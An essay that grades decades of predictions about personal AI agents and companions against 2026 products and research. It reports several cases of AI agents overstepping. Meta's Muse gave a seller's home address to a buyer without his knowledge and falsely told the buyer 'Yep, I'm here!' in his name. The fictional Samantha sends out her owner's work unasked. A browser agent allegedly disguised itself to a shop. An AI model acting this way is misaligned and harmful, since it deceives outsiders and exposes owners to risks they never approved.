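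Reading the screen helps an assistant use software that nobody has connected it to. A program sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a place to click or text to type, and the cycle repeats. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version that could operate a desktop computer. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a browser that carried out tasks while its user watched.

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so an agent usually remembers things by saving notes and searching them later. To run in the background, an agent needs a computer that stays on, either at the owner's home or in a company's data center. Neither memory nor background running was a new idea, but an assistant without them would have to ask every time which friend is vegetarian and would stop working whenever its owner closed the app.

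Assistants still cannot run some errands. Liu and colleagues note that agents in the cloud can use services with a web page or a programming interface, but many everyday apps, including some for banking and government services, have neither.

### How OpenClaw, Muse and dots do a task

Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* describes Meta's example of Muse helping to plan a dinner party. The owner saves a recipe video on Instagram, and Muse turns it into a grocery list. Muse then suggests a menu that suits friends' dietary restrictions, which it remembers from earlier gatherings, and sends the invitations once the owner approves.

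Muse does this on a virtual computer in Meta's data centers, with a separate one for each user. Liu and colleagues, who read a copy of its instructions, report that it has a real web browser that stays logged in between tasks, and that it can schedule jobs for itself. It keeps separate files for its memories, its own character and its owner, and it is instructed to search its records before answering questions about people or dates. On web pages, Muse works from the text descriptions of buttons and fields that screen readers for blind people use. This is safer, but Muse can't operate anything that lacks such a description.

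A separate program called Sentinel controls what leaves that computer. In Meta's words, "Muse proposes actions, but only Sentinel can grant permission." Permission requests go directly to the owner's app, outside the conversation, so Muse can't use the conversation to get around them. An owner can approve something once, for one task, for a limited time or permanently. The owner always sees the exact amount of a purchase with a stored card. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse may complete "low-risk" tasks without asking.

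OpenClaw uses the same general loop of model, tools and saved notes, and Muse's three files have the same names as OpenClaw's. But OpenClaw runs on a machine the owner provides, so what it can access depends much more on the owner. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the typical example of an agent whose character, memory and permitted tools people set explicitly. An owner can limit it to one folder and a spare email account, or carelessly give it access to everything. At least one widely reported mishap followed from broad access.

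OpenAI's dots each have a computer and browser in the cloud too, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When their owner hasn't given them work, they look through the connected apps for something useful to do. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, explains that they search with read-only tools, so a dot can notice an unsent invoice but needs its owner's approval to send it. Since November, dots have also been able to shop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes a wallet that pays with tokens instead of the card number and requires a Face ID check for every purchase. OpenAI offered it first to Pro subscribers in the United States. Sam Altman said that dots were inspired by "the cool versions of what we all watched in movies growing up" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*), so films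 influenced this product as well as Siri.

Maes's agent asked the user when it was unsure, and the user could require more confidence before it took risky actions. Muse and dots instead ask when the action is serious, however confident the software is. That makes sense for spending money, because a language model can be confidently wrong and an owner has no record of fifty similar purchases to check. The drawback is that Muse and dots interrupt people about things they would obviously approve.

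Meta's executives told Axios (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026) that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Wu and colleagues propose counting the effort of supervision when measuring an agent. Their index is U − λP, where U is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, P is the human effort of supervising it, and λ is how heavily that effort counts. A $20 refund might score badly if the owner has to answer six questions to get it.

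Unprompted help also needs a threshold, and Microsoft got Clippy's wrong. *Son of paperclip*, an article from 2001, reports that the company thought the original method for timing Clippy's appearances was too cautious and replaced it with a cruder one that made Clippy pop up more often. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had wanted to keep the original, later wondered whether he should have fought harder. Liu and colleagues write that Muse has a high threshold for starting a conversation, which its owner can adjust.

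### How often they succeed

Meta and OpenAI seem to have published no figures for how often Muse or dots complete everyday errands correctly. Liu and colleagues write that Muse "did not win on a benchmark" and credit its success to a design that lets people follow what it is doing. The best measurements are of earlier agents and the underlying models.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) comes closest to testing ordinary errands. It gave agents 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and people checked the results. OpenAI's Operator completed 61 percent. Most of the other agents did no better than a simple one from early 2024, although their makers had reported much higher scores on easier tests.

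Models have improved quickly since then. OSWorld, a test from 2024, has 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. People completed about 72 percent of them, and the best model then managed 12 percent. Operator's model reached 38 percent in January 2025, and by early 2026 the best models had passed the human figure. An agent from December 2026 would probably do much better than 61 percent on those websites. But in these tests the software gets clear instructions and a clean start, while real errands involve vague requests, old accounts and expired cards.

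An agent with a high success rate can still fail often enough to be a nuisance. Someone who gives an agent ten errands a week and gets 95 percent of them done properly will have a failure about every two weeks. How much that matters depends on Maes's distinction between minor mistakes, such as misfiling a newsletter, and serious ones, such as booking a flight to the wrong Portland.

### The grades

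The claims in the table come from several people, so a total would mean little. Only one claim had a date, and the table omits the date and stretch columns. Reach is for the United States, except for New Scientist, where it is for Britain.

| Source | Claim | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, 1995 | Software keeps unwanted mail away | 2 | Apple's Mail, 2002 | 2 | 2 |
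| Maes, 1995 | A mail program learns its owner's priorities | 3 | Gmail's Priority Inbox, 2010 | 2 | 1 |
| New Scientist, 1994 | A helper that knows its owner's tastes arranges travel | 4 | Muse, 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates, 1995 | A standing request keeps looking for an item | 2 | Google Alerts, 2003 | 2 | 1 |
| Maes, 1997 | An agent buys things while its owner does something else | 3 | None yet | 1 | 0 |
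| Kozierok and Maes, 1992 | An agent answers meeting invitations as its owner would | 3 | OpenClaw, 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates, 1995 | Unrequested suggestions that fit the owner's tastes | 2 | Amazon's recommendations, 1998 | 2 | 2 |
| Maes, 1994 | The computer takes up useful work without a request | 4 | Muse, 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| Negroponte, 1995 | Agents are the main way people use computers | 4 | None yet | 1 | 0 |

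People widely use software that sorts and suggests, which arrived between 1998 and 2010, but hardly anyone yet uses software that runs errands, which arrived in 2025 and 2026. In September 2026, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* described OpenClaw as popular with programmers but said that agents had "yet to catch on widely". A zero for reach counts as an error only for Negroponte, because he said that agents would be dominant.

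Maes told *Wired* in 1995 that she suspected her mail system would be a product within two years, according to Elon University. Gmail's Priority Inbox, which learns from what its owner reads and answers, came 15 years later, 7.5 times her estimate. Even allowing for the short deadline, a 13-year delay is long for a prototype that already worked in the laboratory.

Negroponte's prediction of a collection of specialists is not in the table because it is harder to grade. Agents in 2026 use one general model for nearly everything, which is close to the central character he thought unlikely. But that model does much of its work through thousands of separate apps, each good at one thing.

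The grade for buying is the most debatable. Maes compared a software agent to a travel agent who buys the ticket while the customer gets on with other things. Muse and dots find the item and fill in the form, but the owner has to be there to approve the payment, so the grade is 1, the same as for the paid article in *Starfire*. Manus Cue gives its agents a wallet and lets the owner set the limits, so a reader who thinks Maes had in mind an agent that spends within a fixed budget could reasonably give 2.

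## Assistants that speak and bargain for their owner

Unlike a web form, people and companies may haggle, refuse to talk to software or deliberately give false answers. In some of the stories, the assistant has to deal with them directly. However good the assistant is, it also needs the other side to let it in, use a format it can read and give it true information.

The stories that depended on this most were AT&T's plans for PersonaLink, the messaging network it ran from 1994 to 1996, the *Scientific American* article on the Semantic Web, and the European Union's scenario about the "Digital Me". The table lists what each needed from the rest of the world.

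| Story | Shared format | Open access | Honest counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaLink, 1994 | Shops and devices that all run one programming language | Shops and customers on AT&T's network | Visiting programs that stay within their limits |
| The Semantic Web, 2001 | Clinics, insurers and doctors who describe their data in common vocabularies | Websites and calendars that an authorized agent can read | Correct insurance lists and ratings |
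| The Digital Me, 2001 | Devices of every make that work together everywhere | People who let strangers' devices query their own | Devices that respect one another's privacy settings |

### A marketplace on AT&T's network

General Magic, the company behind PersonaLink's technology, began as a project inside Apple and became a separate firm in 1990, with John Sculley on its board. Its programming language, Telescript, let a program pause on one computer, move over the network with its results so far, and resume on another. Someone who wanted a camera could send a program to a computer where several shops had set up "places", and it would collect each shop's price and return with the best one. The customer's device had to be connected only while the program left and returned, which mattered when connections were slow and expensive. Each program carried a permit that could limit its running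 time and computing use.

In its launch announcement, AT&T called these programs "intelligent assistants" and "extensions of the people who dispatch them". The company had promised every subscriber an electronic mailbox and had planned from the start to offer shopping. Pen-Based Computing's *The Electronic Galleria* (1994) reported that AT&T would license its shopping software from eShop, a two-year-old California company. The Los Angeles Times' *New Service to Allow Consumers Open Access to Networks* (1994) valued the market AT&T was entering at $800 million. Prodigy, CompuServe and America Online already had most of the customers.

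PersonaLink opened across the United States on September 28, 1994. According to Pen-Based Computing, only the Sony Magic Link, which cost about $800, could reach it directly at first. Shops had little reason to write Telescript programs for the owners of one expensive device, and those owners had little to buy. Meanwhile, any shop could put up a web page that anyone with a browser could read.

The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996) reported that by April 1996 PersonaLink was still the only commercial online service that used Telescript and had "failed to attract much business". AT&T (1996) closed it on August 30 of that year and described this as part of its move from private networks to the Internet. In the same announcement, it told customers that their devices would now be able to reach Internet email for the first time. AT&T had dealt with the problem of formats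 by choosing one for everybody, and it could police the programs because it ran the network, but almost nobody else used that network.

### Pete, Lucy and the physical therapist

The Semantic Web had the opposite design, because nobody would own the marketplace. In the scene that opens the article, Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001), in *The Semantic Web*, have Lucy call her brother Pete from a doctor's office. Their mother needs regular physical therapy, and the two will share the driving. Their agents then go to work:

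1. Lucy's agent gets the details of the treatment from the doctor's agent.
2. It looks for therapists whom their mother's insurance covers, within 20 miles of her home, with a rating of "excellent" or "very good".
3. It compares the therapists' open appointments with Lucy's and Pete's calendars and proposes a plan.
4. Pete dislikes the plan because he would have to drive back in the rush hour. His agent searches again with stricter limits, starting from what Lucy's agent has already found.
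5. The new plan uses a closer clinic. Pete has to move a few unimportant appointments, and the clinic is missing from the insurer's list, but the agent has confirmed the coverage in another way.

*Intelligent Software Web Agents* (Kirrane, 2021) describes the whole errand in 14 steps, because the agents of the doctor, the insurer and the therapists all take part. In the article's diagram, which *Software Agents* reproduces, Lucy's agent also negotiates a fee with a service that finds providers.

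Berners-Lee and his co-authors expected software to understand specially structured data, "not human speech and writings". Websites would state each fact in three parts, much like the subject, verb and object of a sentence, such as "Dr. Hartman", "works at" and "this clinic". Each term would have its own web address, where anyone could look up its meaning. Shared files called ontologies would define how terms related to one another, such as that one site's "zip code" is another's "postal code". The article's example of what goes wrong without such definitions is a clown service that delivers birthday balloons to post office boxes, because the customer's database used "address" for the place where bills go. The clinic's office manager would add the data with off-the-shelf software.

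Few office managers ever did this, because the work benefited Lucy rather than the clinic, and only if she had an agent. Nobody had much reason to build the agent until the data existed. Hendler saw this problem early. The US Defense Department's research agency, where he ran the work on agents, paid researchers to produce both free tools and content for them.

The logic was also unfamiliar to programmers used to databases. Most databases treat a missing fact as false, but the main language for ontologies doesn't (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025, *Semantic Web And Software Agents*). The ontology language's approach gives the right result for Pete's clinic, which the insurer covers but leaves off its list.

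Structured data did spread where businesses benefited from publishing it. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a common vocabulary for things such as opening hours, prices and reviews. Many businesses adopted it because search engines could then show their pages more prominently. But they published this data for search engines, and still had no agents that one like Lucy's could communicate with.

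Even perfect formats would not have made the data correct. In 2004 a reader posted a parody, *The Semantic Web Might Work This Way Too!*, to a mailing list of the web's standards body. In the parody, the insurer hasn't updated its list for over a year, and a security update makes Pete's agent stop trusting Lucy's. Because the definitions of "provider" and "physical therapy" are too broad, the agent enters their mother in a kickboxing tournament and charges Pete $500. Real insurers' lists also had errors. When the US government checked the directories of private Medicare plans between 2016 and 2018, about half of the locations had at least one.

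### Hendler asks where the agents are

Hendler (2007), in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, conceded there had been much research and talk but "few real-world implementations". He had co-written the famous scene and helped to fund the field, so he had more reason than most to look for successes. According to Kirrane's summary of the column, he thought the infrastructure agents needed to exchange data was already available. If so, it is unclear why people had built so little on it.

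McBurney and Luck (2007) disagreed, and replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* that agent technology was everywhere. That may well have been true of software that works in the background, but it did not help anyone who wanted an agent to find a therapist.

*I'm Squinting… But No Agents So Far* (Ladd, 2007) gave a more practical answer. Ladd, a software developer, imagined asking an agent to book a dental appointment every six months and to move it if something important came up. Another adult would get the gist and perhaps ask a question or two, but a computer would need every detail in advance. The agent would then have to find the dentist's agent and share a scheduling vocabulary with it. Hendler's infrastructure supplied something like a grammar for such a conversation, but people in most trades had not yet agreed on a vocabulary.

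Eight years later there were still no agents. Verborgh (2015), in *Fostering intelligence by enabling it*, blamed the way companies opened their services to programs. Conference speakers liked to boast that there were more than 12,000 such interfaces, but to Verborgh this meant 12,000 different ways for machines to interact, as if every car came with its own set of pedals. Researchers had also turned to other topics. Kirrane and colleagues ran three topic-detection programs on the field's papers from 2006 to 2015, and intelligent agents did not make the top 40 in any of them.

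Ladd's diagnosis has held up best. Agents began to work once software could handle vague requests in ordinary language, although there was still no agreed vocabulary for describing dentists.

### Dimitrios and his wife

The European scenarios came out in the same year as the Semantic Web article. Burgelman, one of their compilers, recalls in *Slow Food, Slow Growth, Slow ICT* that European policy makers wanted their own vision, which went beyond the American emphasis on infrastructure. Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001), in *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, wrote the stories with 35 experts and stated that the stories "are not predictions". Any grade of their accuracy should mention that disclaimer.

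Dimitrios, aged 32, is having coffee with his boss and doesn't want interruptions. He wears his Digital Me in his clothes, and it answers his calls in the caller's language, with a copy of his voice and accent. When his wife rings, it chats with her, explains what he is doing and tries to put her off, then classes the call as urgent and alerts him. Meanwhile an older man in a nearby metro station has come out without his heart medicine, and his device asks nearby devices for help. Dimitrios takes the same medicine, and his Digital Me responds with a list of pharmacies and alternative drugs, without giving his name or offering his help.

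His wife's emergency turns out to be their son's homework about Egypt. Ten minutes later the boy is on a video call with an Egyptian girl while software translates for them. In another scenario, the agent of a business traveler named Maria bargains with the software of hotel and car-rental chains.

In the longer, less cheerful version of the story, Dimitrios's wife hates the device, suspects him of leading parallel lives and would rather talk to him on the phone. He set up his preferences once, meant to update them and never did.

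Ducatel and colleagues assumed "100% interoperability" for the Digital Me, and the experts thought that common platforms would have to arrive by about 2003 or 2004. Ducatel and colleagues also wrote that the speech recognition it needed in everyday surroundings was "not expected by 2010", the year in which the story takes place. In a 2010 review of the field in *Ambient Intelligence*, José, Rodrigues and Otero found that much of the research still went into creating the basic technologies, "very often from scratch" (quoted in *AmI Innovation Narrative*).

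The story is least accurate about phones. Few people in it still carry one, because screens in cafeterias and other public places ring for them instead. In reality nearly everyone bought a smartphone, and almost all of these phones ran software from Apple or Google. The experts had observed that American companies tended to succeed by dominating a market with their own technology, as Apple and Google did in phones.

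### Software that reads what people read

Google avoided the problem of formats in 2018, when its Duplex software began telephoning restaurants to book tables. Google said that 60 percent of small American businesses that relied on bookings had no online booking system, but with Duplex a restaurant only had to answer the phone and speak English. After people complained that the voice in the first demonstration passed for a human, Google added an announcement that the call was automated.

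Language models did the same for the written web. A model that can read a clinic's page doesn't need the office manager to describe the opening hours a second time for machines. In the 2025 paper *Intelligent Agents*, Charpenay concludes that Hendler's question finally has an answer, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents can operate a browser, but then asks, "Where is the Web?" These agents work from text and pictures meant for people and ignore the structured data that Semantic Web researchers spent years producing. In one test of factual questions, at least 40 percent of the answers came from sources that also existed in machine-readable form, and Charpenay knew of no agent that had used that version.

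Charpenay suspects that agents would be faster or more accurate if they did, which is plausible, but does not test this in the paper. Charpenay also examined four airline booking pages from an early test of web agents. None had a form in its original code for a program to fill in, but an agent that looks at the page as displayed can still book there.

Lucy's errand is still harder than most of what researchers test, because it involves several organizations that each hold part of the information. In WebArena, a widely used test, 5.9 percent of the tasks require an agent to use more than one website. Mind2Web, another such test, has no tasks that require this.

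Shared standards then arrived, but they are much looser than those of 2001. Google followed the Model Context Protocol with Agent2Agent in April 2025, which lets one company's agent describe to another's what it does. That September, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a standard for buying things through an agent. These standards specify how to pass a request along but leave much of the meaning to descriptions in plain language. A model can work out that a "zip code" is a "postal code". Verborgh's complaint still applies, because each platform needs its own tool and may describe it differently, but the differences matter less when the software can read the instructions.

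### Whether shops must let agents in

No clinic turns away Pete's or Lucy's agents. That is natural, since clinics want patients, but the story was already a poor guide to how shops would treat such agents. In 2000, a year before the article came out, a federal court in California barred the company Bidder's Edge from using software to collect eBay's listings without permission.

Agents that buy things have reopened the dispute. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon complained that Comet passed itself off as an ordinary browser and argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. Perplexity replied that software acting for a customer has the same access rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally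 sided with Amazon, reasoning that Comet had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put her order on hold. eBay had meanwhile changed its terms to forbid agents that place orders without human review.

Perplexity's argument is attractive, because a shop can't stop customers from sending a friend with a list. But Amazon also has a business reason to object, which none of the stories mentioned. It took in more than $50 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers paying to be seen, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle may not look at advertisements. Shops might accept agents more readily if the shops were paid for the visits, as the finder service in the Semantic Web diagram was.

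For now, agents shop most easily where the shop's owner has agreed to it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, reports that Meta's agent pays through Stripe's Link and would later support Shop Pay, both of which shops choose to accept. Meta owns both Muse and Facebook Marketplace, where people sell to one another, so no outside shop could block the agent there.

### "Yep, I'm here!"

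In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, listed a computer keyboard on Marketplace and let Muse handle the sale. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) gives the fullest account. Robb said he went into it "like a guinea pig", hoping to avoid the bargaining. Muse negotiated with a buyer, accepted an offer, agreed that the buyer would collect it and gave out Robb's home address.

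Less than a day after Muse started, the buyer was standing outside late at night, and Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Robb knew nothing about any of it until Muse told him afterwards. Robb then told Muse to check with him before agreeing to another pickup. He and the buyer later made up.

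It is unclear whether Muse broke its rules. David Singleton of Meta replied publicly that the company was investigating, and that its investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. As Sood notes, that doesn't settle what happened to Robb, and Robb's screenshots don't show that Muse ignored a refusal. Robb may have approved messages to buyers for the whole sale, as Muse allows, and that approval would have covered a message containing his address. If so, the permission system worked correctly, but it didn't prevent a stranger from coming to his door.

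The scene resembles Dimitrios's coffee break. In both, software speaks as its owner to someone outside while the owner is busy. The European experts gave Dimitrios three privacy levels for his personal data, each for a different circle of people. His Digital Me kept his name from a sick man who might have been glad of his help, whereas Muse gave Robb's address to a stranger to sell a keyboard. A seller eventually has to give the address to a buyer who is collecting. Muse's mistakes were giving it before Robb knew that anyone was coming and then saying he was at home.

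Dimitrios also gets a call about homework that could have waited, whereas Robb heard nothing about an urgent visit. The Digital Me seems to have told Dimitrios's wife the truth about where he was, and she knew all about the device. Robb's buyer got a false answer under Robb's name, and neither article suggests that the buyer knew software was writing it. The experts of 2001 worried about whether Dimitrios could trust other people's devices, but in this sale the buyer was the one who needed truthful answers from someone else's software.

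### The grades

The first four rows show reach in the United States, and the rest show reach in Europe. PersonaLink has no stretch because AT&T promised it for the same year it announced it, and the Semantic Web article has none because it gives no date.

| Story | Claim | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaLink, 1994 | A program goes to online shops and carries out instructions | 3 | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | 2 | 0 | |
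| Semantic Web, 2001 | Finding a clinic by insurance, distance and rating | 2 | Zocdoc, 2007 | 2 | 1 | |
| Semantic Web, 2001 | An agent books the appointments | 3 | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | 2 | 0 | |
| Semantic Web, 2001 | Two people's agents work out a plan together | 4 | None yet | 1 | 0 | |
| Digital Me, 2001 | Answering calls and finding out what the caller wants | 3 | Google's Call Screen, 2018 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
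| Digital Me, 2001 | Speaking to callers in the owner's voice | 4 | Truecaller's assistant, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Digital Me, 2001 | Judging from the conversation whether to interrupt | 4 | None yet | 1 | 0 | over 2.8 |
| Digital Me, 2001 | Helping a stranger without revealing the owner | 4 | None yet | 1 | 0 | over 2.8 |
| Digital Me, 2001 | A video call with live translation into Arabic | 3 | Skype Translator, 2016 | 2 | 0 | 1.7 |
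| Maria, 2001 | An agent bargains with a hotel chain's software | 4 | None yet | 1 | 0 | over 2.8 |

The Digital Me earns 8 of 10 points for capability and none for reach. The zeros for reach count as errors because Ducatel and colleagues described a world where the device was common enough to have replaced the phone. The Swedish company Truecaller offered the copied voice in 2024, when it let some subscribers have a synthetic version of their own voice answer the phone.

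The keyboard sale bears most directly on the claim about interrupting. Software can already sort urgent messages from trivial ones, and Muse stops for approval before certain actions. Together these seem worth a 1. Dimitrios's device also had to follow a conversation and notice when he needed to deal with it himself.

Pete and Lucy's joint plan could reasonably get a higher grade. Two friends who both run OpenClaw can have their agents email each other until they find a free afternoon, and a reader satisfied with that would give the plan a 2. But Lucy's agent also had permission from Pete to see his calendar and from the clinic to see its appointments, and no product on sale in December 2026 seems to arrange all of that for ordinary families.

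## Assistants as companions

Nobody in the corporate films grows fond of the software. The professor in *Knowledge Navigator* treats Phil like a competent secretary, and Julie in *Starfire* gives her computer orders. Yet computer scientists had known for decades that people could become attached to a program. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, which mostly turned what a person typed into a question. He was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. A company that wanted to sell computers to universities had little reason to show this kind of attachment, but novelists and screenwriters built whole stories on it.

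### Four stories

In Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), a computer mind named Jane lives in the network that links a hundred planets and talks to Ender through a jewel in his ear. In Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* (1995), a poor girl named Nell gets a stolen copy of the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, an interactive book that works her life into its stories and teaches her as she grows up. "Be Right Back" (2013), an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, follows Martha, who uses a service that imitates her dead partner, Ash. In the film *Her* (2013), the letter writer Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his operating system, after letting her sort his email.

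| Story | Who becomes attached | Why | Who profits | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane, 1986 | Ender, a space traveler who has outlived nearly everyone he knew | She shares everything he sees and hears | Nobody sells her | He switches her off for a moment, and she turns to someone else |
| The Primer, 1995 | Nell, who is four and neglected | The book answers her, and the actor who voices it comes to love her | The actor earns fees; a nobleman paid for the design, for his granddaughter's sake | Nell grows up and finds the actor |
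| "Be Right Back", 2013 | Martha, pregnant and newly bereaved | The replica sounds like Ash | A company that viewers hardly see | She keeps the replica in the attic |
| *Her*, 2013 | Theodore, who is getting divorced | Samantha is funny, curious and always there | A software company that drops out of the story | Samantha and all the others like her leave |

Card is the most interested in practical dependence. When Jane stops helping him, Ender has to ask a boy to handle his finances because he doesn't know the password to his bank account.

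In Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*, a hired performer named Miranda reads the Primer's lines to Nell, a child she has never met, and gradually works out what kind of home Nell lives in. For comparison, the novel also has a huge number of Chinese orphans whose copies run on software alone. A reader's review of the novel on Worlds Without End says Stephenson is coy about whether the software or Miranda influences Nell more. He was much more direct when someone who hoped to build a real Primer asked him what to get right. Willison (2024), in *A tip from Neal Stephenson*, repeats his answer: "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them."

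Martha's replica of Ash begins as text messages, then becomes a voice on the phone and finally an android. She talks to it constantly and ignores her sister's calls. In the end she can't stand that it obeys her. The real Ash would have refused to leave when she told him to, and she misses his faults as much as his charm.

Jonze had the idea for *Her* after trying a chat program online in the early 2000s, which impressed him for about 20 seconds. GBH's *Spike Jonze Opens His Heart for Her* (2013) reports that he insisted the film was an old-fashioned love story. In the screenplay, Samantha sends the best of Theodore's letters to a publisher under his name without asking him, and he is delighted. Later he says "But you're mine" when she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them.

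### The grades

The table has no date or stretch column. Card's story is set more than 3,000 years from now and Stephenson's in the twenty-second century, so nothing in them can be late yet. The two works from 2013 are undated. Kinolime's *The Most Accurate Future* places *Her* in 2025, which would make its conversations about a year early, but that date isn't in the film. Reach refers to Britain for "Be Right Back" and to the United States for the others.

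| Story | Claim | Difficulty | First product to do it in full | Capability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | A voice in the ear that shares what its owner sees and hears | 4 | Ray-Ban Meta's live AI, 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| Jane | It runs all its owner's finances | 3 | None yet | 1 | 0 |
| The Primer | Stories and lessons that fit one child for years | 4 | None yet | 1 | 0 |
| The Primer | A hired actor voices the character live for one child | 2 | None yet | 1 | 0 |
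| "Be Right Back" | A replica writes as the dead person wrote | 3 | Project December, 2020 | 2 | 0 |
| "Be Right Back" | It speaks in the dead person's voice | 4 | Super Brain, 2023 | 2 | 0 |
| "Be Right Back" | It has a body that could pass for the dead person's | 5 | None yet | 0 | 0 |
| *Her* | People fall in love with software that talks | 2 | Replika, 2017 | 2 | 0 |
| *Her* | One personality talks with thousands of people at once | 2 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 2 |
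| *Her* | It is aware of all those relationships together | 4 | None yet | 0 | 0 |
| *Her* | It leaves for reasons of its own | 5 | None yet | 0 | 0 |
| *Her* | It sends out its owner's work without asking | 3 | OpenClaw, 2025 | 2 | 0 |

*Her* scores 60 percent for capability (6 of 10 points), compared with 93 percent for *Knowledge Navigator*. Three claims from the companion stories score 0 for capability, while no claim from the corporate stories does. One of the three requires a convincing artificial body, and the other two require a single mind with a life of its own.

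Samantha's thousands of conversations in *Her* were, if anything, an underestimate of how widely people would use chatbots. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found in May that 65 percent of American adults had used one in the past week. But Samantha knows about all 641 people she loves, while companies run many separate copies of a model, and no copy has access to what another is saying to its user, so a user has no rivals in the sense that upsets Theodore.

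The grade for leaving is debatable, because since August 2025 some of Anthropic's Claude models have been able to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. But the user can immediately start another, so a grade of 0 seems right.

### Who has a companion

Adults don't often describe their own use as companionship. In February 2026, 4 percent of American adults said they had ever used a chatbot for company and 10 percent for emotional support or advice, compared with 42 percent for searching, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that support is more common among younger adults. A separate Pew survey found that 12 percent of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support and 16 percent for casual conversation, as Silberling (2026) reported in *About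 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*.

Surveys that ask broader questions get higher figures. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts the share of online adults with a significant emotional or social involvement with AI at 27 percent. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an awful day at work might answer yes to that question but no to Pew's. The reach grade uses Pew's 4 percent because the films are about people who treat software as a partner.

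Message records also suggest that companionship is a small share of use but involves many people. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a sample of messages and found that 1.9 percent concerned relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT was then handling about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share comes to nearly 50 million messages a day.

In Jonze's *Her*, Theodore falls in love with a general-purpose assistant, not a product sold as a girlfriend. Jonze was right that relationships could start this way, which many people in the industry missed. *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) studied about 1,500 popular posts from an online forum for people with AI partners. More of the posters had drifted into the relationship while using a chatbot for something else than had set out to find one, and far more of the partners were on ChatGPT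 than on companionship apps. The forum's members are the people most like Theodore, though they are hardly typical of chatbot users.

The fiction was less accurate about users' ages. Three of its four main characters are adults whose loneliness has an obvious cause, such as a divorce or a death. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, reported in 2025 that 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Its 2026 survey covered 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and asked about chatbots of every kind. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36 percent of nine-year-olds had used one, although the most popular services require users to be at least 13. However, only 11 percent of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot".

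### Loneliness and dependence

In the film *Her*, Theodore is lonely before he meets Samantha, an AI assistant, and his life improves for a while. Researchers have tried to find out whether people who use AI companions are usually lonely beforehand and whether their lives then improve.

The best-known experiment is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The study randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, neutral voice or expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less emotional dependence.

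Newspapers reported the study's finding that people who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable by the end. But Fang and colleagues set only a small daily minimum and let people choose how much more to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the study also used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. This is good evidence of relief over minutes and days, which roughly corresponds to the part of the film *Her* where Theodore is happy.

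Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a longer study, in which they made a model more or less eager for a relationship and assigned more than 3,500 people to different versions for a month. Over time, people enjoyed the eager versions less but showed more signs of attachment, and the researchers found no clear benefit to emotional or social health. Because they chose which version each person used, loneliness at the start can't explain the attachment.

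Large surveys link some kinds of AI use to poorer mental health, but they cannot show whether one causes the other. Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,100 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. People with few friends were more likely to use it for companionship, and those who did so intensively reported lower well-being. Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. That figure covers all uses of AI, so it is weak evidence about companions in particular.

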